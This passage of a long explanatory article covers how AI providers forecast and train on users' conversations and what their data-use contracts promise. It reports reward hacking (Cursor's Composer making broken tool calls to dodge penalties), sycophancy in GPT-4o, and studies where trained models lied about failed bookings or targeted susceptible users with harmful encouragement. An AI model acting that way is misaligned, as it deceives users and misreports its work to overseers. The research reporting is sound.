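If public conversations gave equally good forecasts, providers would have less reason to replay private ones, and outsiders could run the test themselves. OpenAI tried forecasting with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

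Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. Forecasts from WildChat were also right about which of two models would show less of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is better than one might expect from conversations that were two or three years old. An outside group could use WildChat to separate common faults from rare ones, but not to choose with confidence between two similar models.

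Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that errors with public data were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours they link most closely to agents, such as lying about tools and promising background work. WildChat contains little agentic use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. WildChat still brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use.

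Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. In the paper, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonest behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll included more models and found a similar small increase overall, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because a grader can't easily tell that a confident answer hides doubt without seeing the reasoning.

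Public conversations allow comparisons that private ones don't. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether both methods detect the same dangerous tendencies or mostly measure ordinary quality. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the test with o3 barely changed the order, but this doesn't rule out that bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

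OpenAI could only establish how far to trust WildChat by comparing it with private traffic. An outsider using WildChat to test another company's model can't make that comparison, and the dataset may suit OpenAI's models unusually well because it came from OpenAI's users. Another provider could help most by running the same comparison and publishing the errors. That would show researchers how to interpret public data without giving them anyone's private conversations.

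### Other companies and outside checks

The tests Anthropic has described use real traffic less directly. For the honesty tests of Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another model look for misleading behaviour. In an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used clusters from Clio, the system that Tamkin and colleagues described, to help generate 3,170 of 3,600 tasks for a test of the model's preferences. Inventing tasks from clusters exposes less private text than replaying conversations, but it doesn't give a rate to compare with real use after release. A company could also replay conversations internally without publishing the results.

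OpenAI now regularly includes replay in its safety reports. In the April report for GPT-5.5, it called the method "still experimental" and warned of significant biases. In the July report for GPT-5.6, it forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise by 40%, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and judged this acceptable. OpenAI says simulation has informed its mitigations and deployment decisions, but these reports do not describe a forecast delaying or stopping a launch.

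The July report also skipped the fifth step for the previous model. OpenAI said it had changed its simulation too much since April to compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with what happened, and promised to make this possible in future. Improving the method is reasonable, but a company that changes its measurements between every forecast and outcome never has to find out that its forecasts were wrong. A company could avoid this by keeping the old graders and running them once more on the new traffic.

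Outsiders can read the forecasts that OpenAI registered for GPT-5.4, but they can't check them by counting the cases themselves. Checking may become easier, since *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from inside the company. To check a forecast, such a group would need the frozen grading instructions and a fresh random sample of real conversations, and would have to grade some of those conversations without OpenAI's model.

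## Training models on users' conversations and reactions

Training a model on a conversation changes the model's parameters, also called weights, and so affects everyone who uses the model afterwards, whereas replaying a conversation through a new model leaves that model unchanged.

A provider can train a model on users' conversations and reactions in several ways. It can keep only the user's request and have the model generate new answers, which a program or another model scores. It can pay someone to write a better answer for the model to imitate. It can collect ratings and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate a reply. If the provider also runs the product, it can reward the model whenever users keep the model's output. All of these methods except imitation use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training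 makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### Customers' prompts in InstructGPT

OpenAI built InstructGPT in 2022 to make GPT-3 follow instructions instead of continuing a text. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), most of the prompts used in training came from the Playground, a web page where API customers could try out models. OpenAI told these customers in a recurring notice that it might train on what they typed. The team left out requests from customers' live products, took at most 200 prompts per user and filtered personal details out of the training prompts.

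| Training step | Prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What paid contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | about 13,000 | customers and contractors | a model answer |
| Reward model | 33,000 | customers and contractors | a ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | customers | nothing |

The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score, r(x, y). The difference between two scores determines how likely a contractor is to prefer the first answer:

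$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the chance that a contractor prefers the first is 50%, and if the first leads by 2, it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. In the last step, the language model answered customers' prompts and learned to write answers with higher scores. A penalty for drifting too far from the imitation model made it harder for the language model to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

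Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. The test prompts came from customers whose data OpenAI had not used for training. These customers had written the prompts for InstructGPT, which could have given it an advantage, but the results barely changed with prompts written for GPT-3.

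InstructGPT is also early evidence that real requests are useful for training. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Public collections tend to contain tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and factual questions. These tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. The prompts don't fully explain the contractors' preference, though, because InstructGPT also learned from contractors' answers and rankings.

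Customers supplied the questions for InstructGPT, but about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI had screened and given detailed instructions, judged the answers. Later systems also let users judge answers.

### Rewards from code that programmers keep

Cursor makes a code editor, so it can see what programmers do with a model's output. Its Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

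Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Cursor could give the model 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model scores best by showing nothing otherwise. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

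Each update changes how the model behaves, so data from the old version is a poor basis for the next update. Cursor therefore sends the new version to users and collects fresh reactions, a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers had previously accepted 30 out of 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, so the model seems mainly to have learned to withhold suggestions that users would have rejected.

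Cursor later did the same with Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens from real use, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, checks the new version on its own tests and releases it. This cycle takes about five hours. Cursor then ran an A/B test, giving different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error.

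Cursor trains on live use because simulating a user is much harder than simulating a computer. Cursor's Federico Cassano also says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and behaves differently in each.

Live training also gave Composer new ways to exploit its reward. Cursor originally threw out examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the drop in editing and changed the reward.

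Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users complain when work doesn't get done. This argument is good for faults that a programmer can see, but much weaker for a security hole in working code, which the programmer may accept and keep for years. Rejections are also unreliable. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user was interrupted.

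### Hearts, thumbs and the GPT-4o rollback

Chatbot replies usually can't be checked by running them, as code can, so providers have to rely on whether users liked them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies from its Meta AI chatbot would get a heart reaction. Meta then trained a chat model on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and tested it on real users.

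| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users give hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so the 28% rise means 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The model got them largely by becoming more cheerful. It also learned to end conversations, because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. In one case, it kept saying "bye" to a user who was still typing. The reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones and sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals, which users seldom like.

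OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honest advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's hidden instructions on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

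The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It said the ratings probably made the problem worse because users can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI doesn't describe a test that removed only the ratings, so it is unclear how much they contributed. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

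OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the small group of users in its A/B test liked it. That test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because one of its measures was thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B results are good. Ryan Lowe, who helped lead the InstructGPT work and has since left OpenAI, called using thumbs-up data at all "risky" in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

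Ratings can make a model more sycophantic even if most users value honesty. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that sycophancy rises when sycophantic replies are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 possible replies flatter the user, but four of the ten highest-scoring replies do. Training the model to write more like those ten would raise the share of flattering replies from 20% towards 40%.

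Ratings of Claude show a similar bias. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, with the most common type occurring in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it immediately afterwards, which a rating given when the draft appeared would not have reflected.

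### Models that learn whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training could produce behavior worse than flattery. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

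In one setting, the model was a booking assistant whose booking tool always failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to say that it had booked the ticket. In another, it talked to people about problems such as drug use, and learned to encourage users who wanted approval for a harmful choice.

In the therapy setting simulated by Williams and colleagues, only 2% of users were susceptible, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The model still learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave them that encouragement, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. An average over all users would hardly show the harm, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often didn't detect it either.

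Attempts to fix the problem had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the booking assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

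These experiments show that the training method can produce manipulation, but they don't measure how often it would do so with real people. The simulated users followed scripts that rewarded bad behaviour, and the researchers call one of their settings unrealistic. In the 2% experiment, the model received a description of each user's personality, although the effect remained when the susceptible users' descriptions didn't call them gullible.

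Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of the settings with 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Larger models exploited susceptible users less in the therapy setting, with a rank correlation between size and harm of −0.84. In the settings where users asked for advice or discussed politics, larger models did more harm, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. Telling the model in the advice setting that it was a therapist was enough to remove the correlation between size and harm. A provider therefore can't assume that a model that behaves well in one product will behave well in another.

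The study also found that models had some protection against learning harmful behavior. Its method rewards only replies that the model already tends to produce, and safety training makes harmful replies rare, so the model has fewer chances to learn from them. Two models without safety training became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models. But this protection was hard to measure in advance. One model showed no sign of targeting susceptible users at the start of training, yet ended up worse than two smaller ones.

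Selling to an audience creates similar incentives. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. This happened even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

If an AI judge's ratings replace users' ratings, the judge's instructions can introduce the same bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that training can increase a model's agreement with users when the judge's instructions treat validating users or not correcting them as being supportive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training models to be truthful can instead reward deception that is harder to detect.

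Limiting how ratings can influence training seems more promising. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes considering only models that are no more sycophantic than the original, and choosing the one closest to the result of normal training. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness, so that a cheerful goodbye can't make up for an unhelpful answer. Both methods need a good measure of the quality they protect, and GPT-4o's launch tests included no such measure for sycophancy.

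### Why deleting a conversation does not undo training

Memorisation means that a model can reproduce passages from its training data. Training a model to imitate a text raises the probability it assigns to each word given the words before it. If a passage is distinctive or appears many times, the model may later complete it exactly when someone types the opening. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted names and contact details from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, including some text that appeared in only one training document.

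OpenAI meant its filter for personal details to lower this risk for InstructGPT's customers, but such a filter would leave the law firm's indemnity formula in the prompt.

The risk also depends on how the provider uses the data. Training a model to imitate the firm's redrafted clause teaches it that exact wording. Training on a thumbs-up is much less likely to make the model repeat the clause, because a thumbs-up contains almost no text, but it can still change how the model drafts clauses for everyone.

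Deleting a conversation keeps it out of future training but doesn't restore the weights the model had before it was trained on that conversation. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reinforcement learning changes the weights gradually in response to the reward model's scores. Each step starts from the weights that the previous steps produced, so the provider can't simply subtract one conversation's contribution.

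A provider can't reliably remove a conversation's effect on a model by subtracting the change it made to the weights, because later changes depended on it. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and training on each conversation moves it halfway towards a target. Conversation A has a target of 8, so it moves the weight to 4. Conversation B has a target of 4, so it leaves the weight there. If the provider then subtracts the 4 that A added, the weight returns to 0, but training on B alone would have moved it to 2. The same dependence exists in large models, which have billions of weights.

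Retraining the model without the conversation would remove its effect, but this is expensive. The provider could save money by restarting from a copy saved before the conversation was used, but would then have to redo all the later training. If the conversation was used a month ago and a new version is trained every five hours, that could mean redoing up to 144 versions. If the conversation also helped train a reward model, the provider would have to retrain that too. Faster "unlearning" methods are meant to make the finished model behave as if it had never seen the conversation, but it is difficult to prove that no effect remains.

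Before training on users' conversations, a provider can give users time to change their minds about allowing it. It can also apply differential privacy during training, though this usually reduces the model's quality. Whether a user has agreed to such training depends on the contract and the account settings.

### Which signals are safer

The best argument for training on real traffic is that it contains tasks and failures that testers would not invent. InstructGPT supports the claim about tasks. The Excel macro that deleted whole rows is a good example of such a failure, because a provider could turn the conversation into a practice task. The task would reward the model for asking which cells the user means, regardless of the user's mood.

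A provider can also improve a misuse filter by training it on real requests that got past the previous version. The filter only scores text, so it can't learn to win approval by flattering users. The labels should come from reviewers or written rules, because a filter trained on users' reactions would learn to treat refusals as bad, as Meta's reward model did.

Written corrections contain more information than ratings. For *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend had two models revise faulty replies from 1,000 real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The complaint raised the larger model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the smaller one's from 26% to 53%. When only the revision that used the complaint fixed the fault, an AI judge preferred it in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller one's. A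 provider that relied entirely on AI judges could therefore discard revisions that fixed the fault.

This experiment tested revision, not training, and the judgments of the model used to count the fixes often differed from those of human reviewers on the real conversations. Results from other studies vary. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the content of users' feedback helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear gains from training on users' comments, though it used a fixed set of conversations rather than training continuously on new ones. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) found that shoppers' behaviour mainly improved a model's recommendations, while their stated corrections improved its replies.

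Corrections also need sorting, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues judged that only 48% applied to everyone who might ask the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model should change that recipe, but it shouldn't learn to make every pasta recipe vegan.

A signal is safer when it depends on whether the work succeeded and the model can't raise it by influencing the user. The signals below are ordered from safer to riskier by judgement rather than measurement, because the studies used very different models and users.

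| Signal | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Independent check, such as a program's tests | Anything the tests don't cover |
| Specific correction that a reviewer has confirmed | Faults that the user didn't notice |
| Edit that stays in the code | Hidden flaws, and edits the model avoided making |
| Suggestion accepted immediately | Faults that appear later |
| Thumbs-up, heart or time spent chatting | Flattery, false claims and later regret |

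For the law firm, even an edit that stays in the document would be weak evidence that the edit was good. A lawyer may keep a badly drafted clause because it reads well, and find the mistake only when the contract ends up in court years later. A provider that wanted to train on contract reviews would do better to pay experienced lawyers to check a sample, much as OpenAI paid contractors to judge InstructGPT's answers.

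## What data-use terms promise and what they leave open

Whether a provider may train on a lawyer's question depends mainly on which account the lawyer uses. Commercial terms cover the contract tool's API traffic, but consumer terms apply if the lawyer pastes the same clause into a personal chatbot account.

### How the defaults changed

OpenAI has reworded its promise to businesses at least twice since it stopped training on API data by default on 1 March 2023. In its terms of 14 March 2023, it promised not to use API content to develop or improve its services, but reserved the right to use content from its other services, such as ChatGPT. In its business terms of November 2023, it made the promise without exceptions. By May 2025, it had added the words "unless Customer explicitly agrees to such use", so a business can now opt in.

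Anthropic's consumer terms became less protective. Under an earlier privacy policy, Anthropic trained on a conversation only if the user had opted in or reported it to the company, or if it came up for safety review. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 28 August 2025) announced the current training setting for personal accounts and the five-year retention that comes with it. The change applied only to new and resumed chats. Existing users had until 8 October to choose a setting, and after that they had to choose one before they could continue using Claude.

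Anthropic described the change to Claude's data-use terms as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are accurate, but Wheeler's matters more for people who don't read pop-ups. Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, explains that Anthropic may use the data unless users actively refuse. The same setting applies whether users are on the free plan or the most expensive one.

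Opting out doesn't stop all training. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company still trains on conversations that users give feedback on and on those flagged for safety review. For flagged conversations, the earlier policy gave the example of training models for the trust and safety team. The newer terms also allow training on them to "advance our safety research", but don't specify which models this covers.

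*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies for consumer chatbots from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the data indefinitely. Most, but not all, let users opt out. Google and Meta may also use data from their other products. Four of the six appeared to train on children's chats.

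The study examines what the policies allow, so it doesn't show what the companies did. King and colleagues say they used policies from May 2025, when Claude users still had to opt in, but their finding that all six companies train by default fits Anthropic only after the August change. ChatGPT users could still opt out under OpenAI's terms of January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

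The main rules for three kinds of account are as follows.

| | OpenAI, business | Anthropic, commercial | Anthropic, consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training by default | No | No | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Usual retention | Up to 30 days for API abuse logs | 30 days for Claude Code | 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off |
| Feedback | Free for OpenAI to use | Free for Anthropic to use | Used for training even after an opt-out |
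| Safety | May use content to prevent abuse | May keep and review content sent to certain models | May train on flagged chats even after an opt-out |
| Metadata and derived data | Metadata is outside "Customer Content" | Not named in "Customer Content" | Not named in "Materials", the term for inputs, outputs |

### "Develop or improve" and "train models"

OpenAI and Anthropic word their commercial promises differently. OpenAI "will not use Customer Content to develop or improve the Services". Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". In both contracts, customer content means inputs and outputs.

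OpenAI's ban on using customer data to improve "the Services" covers more activities than Anthropic's ban on training models, because a company can improve a service without training a model. But OpenAI's ban depends on what counts as "the Services", while Anthropic's applies to any model. The US government version of the company's agreement, approved in April 2026, defines "the Services" as OpenAI's services for businesses, enterprises and developers. If the same definition applies to other customers, the ban would not by itself stop OpenAI from using their data to improve consumer ChatGPT or an unreleased research model.

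Dinneen and Vagle (2026) argue in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* that both promises leave large gaps. They ask whether a provider could still use customer information to create benchmarks, tune system prompts or train separate classifiers. However, they quote only the bans themselves, and each contract has another clause that closes much of the gap.

The sentence just before the ban in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allows the company to use customer content only as necessary to provide the customer with the services, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Any other use breaks the contract, whether or not it improves anything. The April 2026 government version contains the same sentence. Dinneen and Vagle recommend that contracts list the permitted uses and forbid everything else, as OpenAI's agreement already does for customer content.

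Anthropic's equivalent is in the confidentiality section of its contract. Customer content counts as confidential information, which Anthropic may use only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract.

Suppose a provider has a law firm's contract reviews and considers four ways to use them. The table gives the most natural reading of each promise, though an arbitrator might read some of them differently.

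| Use | Ban on training models | Ban on developing or improving the services | Effect of the other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the reviews into a benchmark | Does not cover it | Probably forbids it | Probably forbidden under both contracts |
| Copy the firm's method into a system prompt | Does not cover it | Forbids it for business services | Forbidden under both contracts |
| Train a safety classifier | Forbids it | Unclear | OpenAI's permission to prevent abuse may allow it |
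| Decide whether to sell a contract-review tool | Does not cover it | Unclear | Forbidden if the decision uses the text, unclear if it uses only metadata |

Running a benchmark doesn't change a model's weights, so a ban on training doesn't cover it, even if the company later uses the scores to decide how to train. Anthropic could argue that testing is part of running the service. Its *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), which sets out the company's duties for personal data, lets it process that data to verify or maintain the quality of its services and to fix bugs. This could cover checking that the current model still reads long contracts properly, but it would be a much weaker justification for using a customer's contracts to develop the next model.

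If the provider takes the firm's instruction to list the defined terms first and copies it into a system prompt, no training is involved, but the provider is using confidential content for its own benefit. The provider could argue that its own engineers thought of the instruction, because both contracts exempt information that a company develops independently.

The third case is the least clear. A safety classifier is a model, so Anthropic's commercial terms seem to forbid training one on customer content. But in its *Data policies* for Claude Code, Anthropic promises only that it won't train "generative models", and a classifier that produces a misuse score usually isn't one. OpenAI's clause allows using customer content to prevent abuse but not to improve the services, and training a better abuse filter arguably does both. The government version is clearer because it also forbids training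 "any models" on customer content except for the customer's own benefit.

The same version forbids using customer content "for commercial advantage", which would rule out reading the firm's reviews to choose a new product. But the provider may not need to read them, because its account records could already show that law firms' spending is growing fast.

### Data outside the definitions

Dinneen and Vagle's argument is much stronger for metadata and derived data. Anthropic defines outputs as "responses generated by the Services to Inputs". If Anthropic's software labels a customer's conversation "contract review, supply agreement" for internal use, the customer never receives that label, so it may not count as an output. OpenAI distinguishes system data from customer content in a separate addendum for government customers.

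The confidentiality clauses may still protect some derived data. A summary such as "Check whether change-of-control clauses remove indemnity caps" repeats the firm's method, so the firm could argue that the summary is as confidential as the original. It would have a much weaker argument that a count of contract reviews across 90 firms is confidential.

Confidentiality terms may not cover usage volumes, because the provider compiles them from its own records and may say that the customer never disclosed them in confidence. These volumes can still be commercially sensitive. In 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that a provider could use its API to infer a business customer's size and "precise growth trajectories".

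Privacy clauses don't solve this problem. Anthropic's data processing addendum limits the purposes for which the company may use personal data, but the law firm's indemnity formula isn't personal data.

Dinneen and Vagle suggest defining customer content to include everything a provider infers or synthesises from a customer's use. The provider could then use that content only in ways the contract lists, such as counting tokens. This would bar the product decision based on spending records unless the provider negotiated an exception.

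The terms also leave a gap when a business's content reaches the provider through someone else's account. Suppose the supplier of the contract tool offers it as an app inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's app terms let OpenAI use what the app returns in a conversation as the user's own agreement allows, which can include developing and improving its services. The supplier might therefore keep its API traffic out of training but expose the same contract reviews to such use through its app.

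### Feedback and volunteered data

When a consumer presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down in Claude, Anthropic stores the related conversation as part of the feedback and keeps it for five years. A lawyer who has opted out of training can therefore make a whole conversation available for training with one click.

The business contracts are less clear about ratings. Anthropic may use a customer's feedback without obligation, and OpenAI may use it "without restriction or compensation". OpenAI's government version defines feedback only as feedback about the services. If a lawyer rates an answer and the conversation is sent with the rating, the provider might treat the conversation as feedback, while the law firm would say it remains confidential content. Claude Code's session survey avoids this problem because it records only the rating, and Anthropic says it cannot use the survey responses for training.

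An email to the provider can reveal more than a rating does. If the contract tool's supplier emails the suggestion that the model always list the defined terms first, the supplier has described its best method in what looks very much like feedback, so the provider can probably use that method freely.

Businesses can also choose to share their data. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes how organisations can contribute their Claude Code sessions for training. An administrator opts in for everyone in the organisation, and Anthropic keeps the data for up to two years, even if the organisation leaves. Organisations with zero data retention can't join.

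The page limits the sharing to Claude Code inputs and outputs sent through Anthropic's own API. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* are broader. Once sharing is on, they allow Anthropic to use data the customer "submits to the Services". A company that wants the narrower limit should have it written into its agreement.

Anthropic's page presents better coding models as the benefit of taking part and mentions no discount. Dinneen and Vagle think providers might pay for data or sell customers specialised models trained on it. Suppose a supplier spends $10,000 a month with a provider that offers 20% off in return for its transcripts. The supplier saves $24,000 a year, which is a good deal if the transcripts contain only routine code, but not if they reveal the method that makes its product worth buying. The transcripts may also include its customers' files, in which case it needs their permission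 as well as its administrator's.

### What happens if a provider breaks its promise

A customer would struggle to detect a breach of these terms, because only the provider knows what it used for training or testing. Anthropic lets customers audit its compliance with the data processing addendum, normally no more than once a year and at their own expense. But the addendum's limits on how data can be used apply to personal data, so the audit might not cover a benchmark built from contracts that customers submitted, with the names removed. OpenAI gives customers its independent audit reports on request, but these cover security controls and wouldn't necessarily reveal how its staff use the data.

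Even a customer who can prove misuse could recover little. Suppose the supplier pays Anthropic $200,000 a year and loses $5 million in profit because Anthropic misuses its confidential content. As far as the law allows, the contract excludes lost profits and caps damages at the last 12 months' fees, so the supplier could recover at most $200,000.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also has a 12-month cap, but it allows claims for lost profits after a breach of confidentiality and lifts the cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A supplier that could prove deliberate copying might therefore claim the full $5 million. Both companies normally send disputes to private arbitration, so other customers might never hear about the case.

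A regulator has more power to investigate. In the 2024 warning, FTC staff wrote that a company may break the law if it promises not to train on customer data and then trains on it, directly or through "workarounds". They also warned against changing terms quietly, hiding disclosures in fine print and leaving out facts that would affect a customer's decision to buy. The same duties apply to promises made in advertising and on online marketplaces.

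The FTC had already made companies delete models built with unlawfully obtained consumer data, and King and colleagues cite three such cases from 2022 and 2023. A provider would fear such an order far more than repaying a year's fees. But the FTC's warning was a staff post and created no new rule, and King and colleagues reported in 2025 that the agency had taken no privacy action against a developer of large language models.

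### When the terms, owner or software changes

Anthropic can change its commercial terms with 30 days' notice, or immediately if a change in the law requires it. Changes don't apply retroactively, so a new clause shouldn't let Anthropic train on contracts that a firm sent while the old terms prohibited it. The firm still needs to check the terms regularly, because data it sends later may fall under different rules. Anthropic has already used supplementary terms to override zero data retention for certain models. By contrast, OpenAI's government agreement requires both sides to sign any material change.

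If Anthropic sold all or most of its business, it could transfer its customers' contracts to the buyer without asking them. The buyer would inherit the promise not to train on customers' content and the power to change that promise with 30 days' notice. OpenAI needs a government customer's approval before transferring that customer's agreement.

Customers may learn little from public documents around a change of owner, as Cursor's data terms show. SpaceX has reportedly bought Cursor, whose code editor sends customers' work to models from several companies. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026) records an update of 3 September that added Meta to the companies whose retention policies Cursor's page directed users to. SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Anthropic were already listed.

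In late August, ConductAtlas had also found that Cursor removed two sentences about embeddings of customers' code and related metadata. The removal leaves customers with less information about how Cursor handles this data, though it doesn't show that Cursor began using the data differently. The list of outside model providers doesn't help them much, because a parent company could influence Cursor's own data practices in ways an ordinary supplier could not.

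Customers also need to know what data their software sends. The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) reports that a researcher known as cereblab found that Grok Build, a coding agent, uploaded an entire code repository after a prompt told it to reply "OK" and read nothing. The Stochastic Parrot is an AI-run news site, so the article is weak evidence by itself. According to the article, the upload went to a storage address through a channel separate from the model's. The model may therefore have obeyed the instruction while the software around it copied the files.

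The site reports that it then ran a similar test three times each on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. It planted unique strings in four places, searched the outgoing traffic for them and for signs of a packaged repository, and found neither in any of the nine runs. The largest upload apart from requests to the models was about 400 kilobytes of Codex usage metrics, which contained no file content. The test covered only one prompt on one machine with default settings, so an agent might still upload files in other circumstances.

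A law firm could repeat this test before giving a coding agent access to its client files. It would need to plant its own strings, record the traffic during normal work and test again after each software update. This would show which files leave the firm's computers, but the firm would still depend on the provider's promises about what happens to them afterwards.

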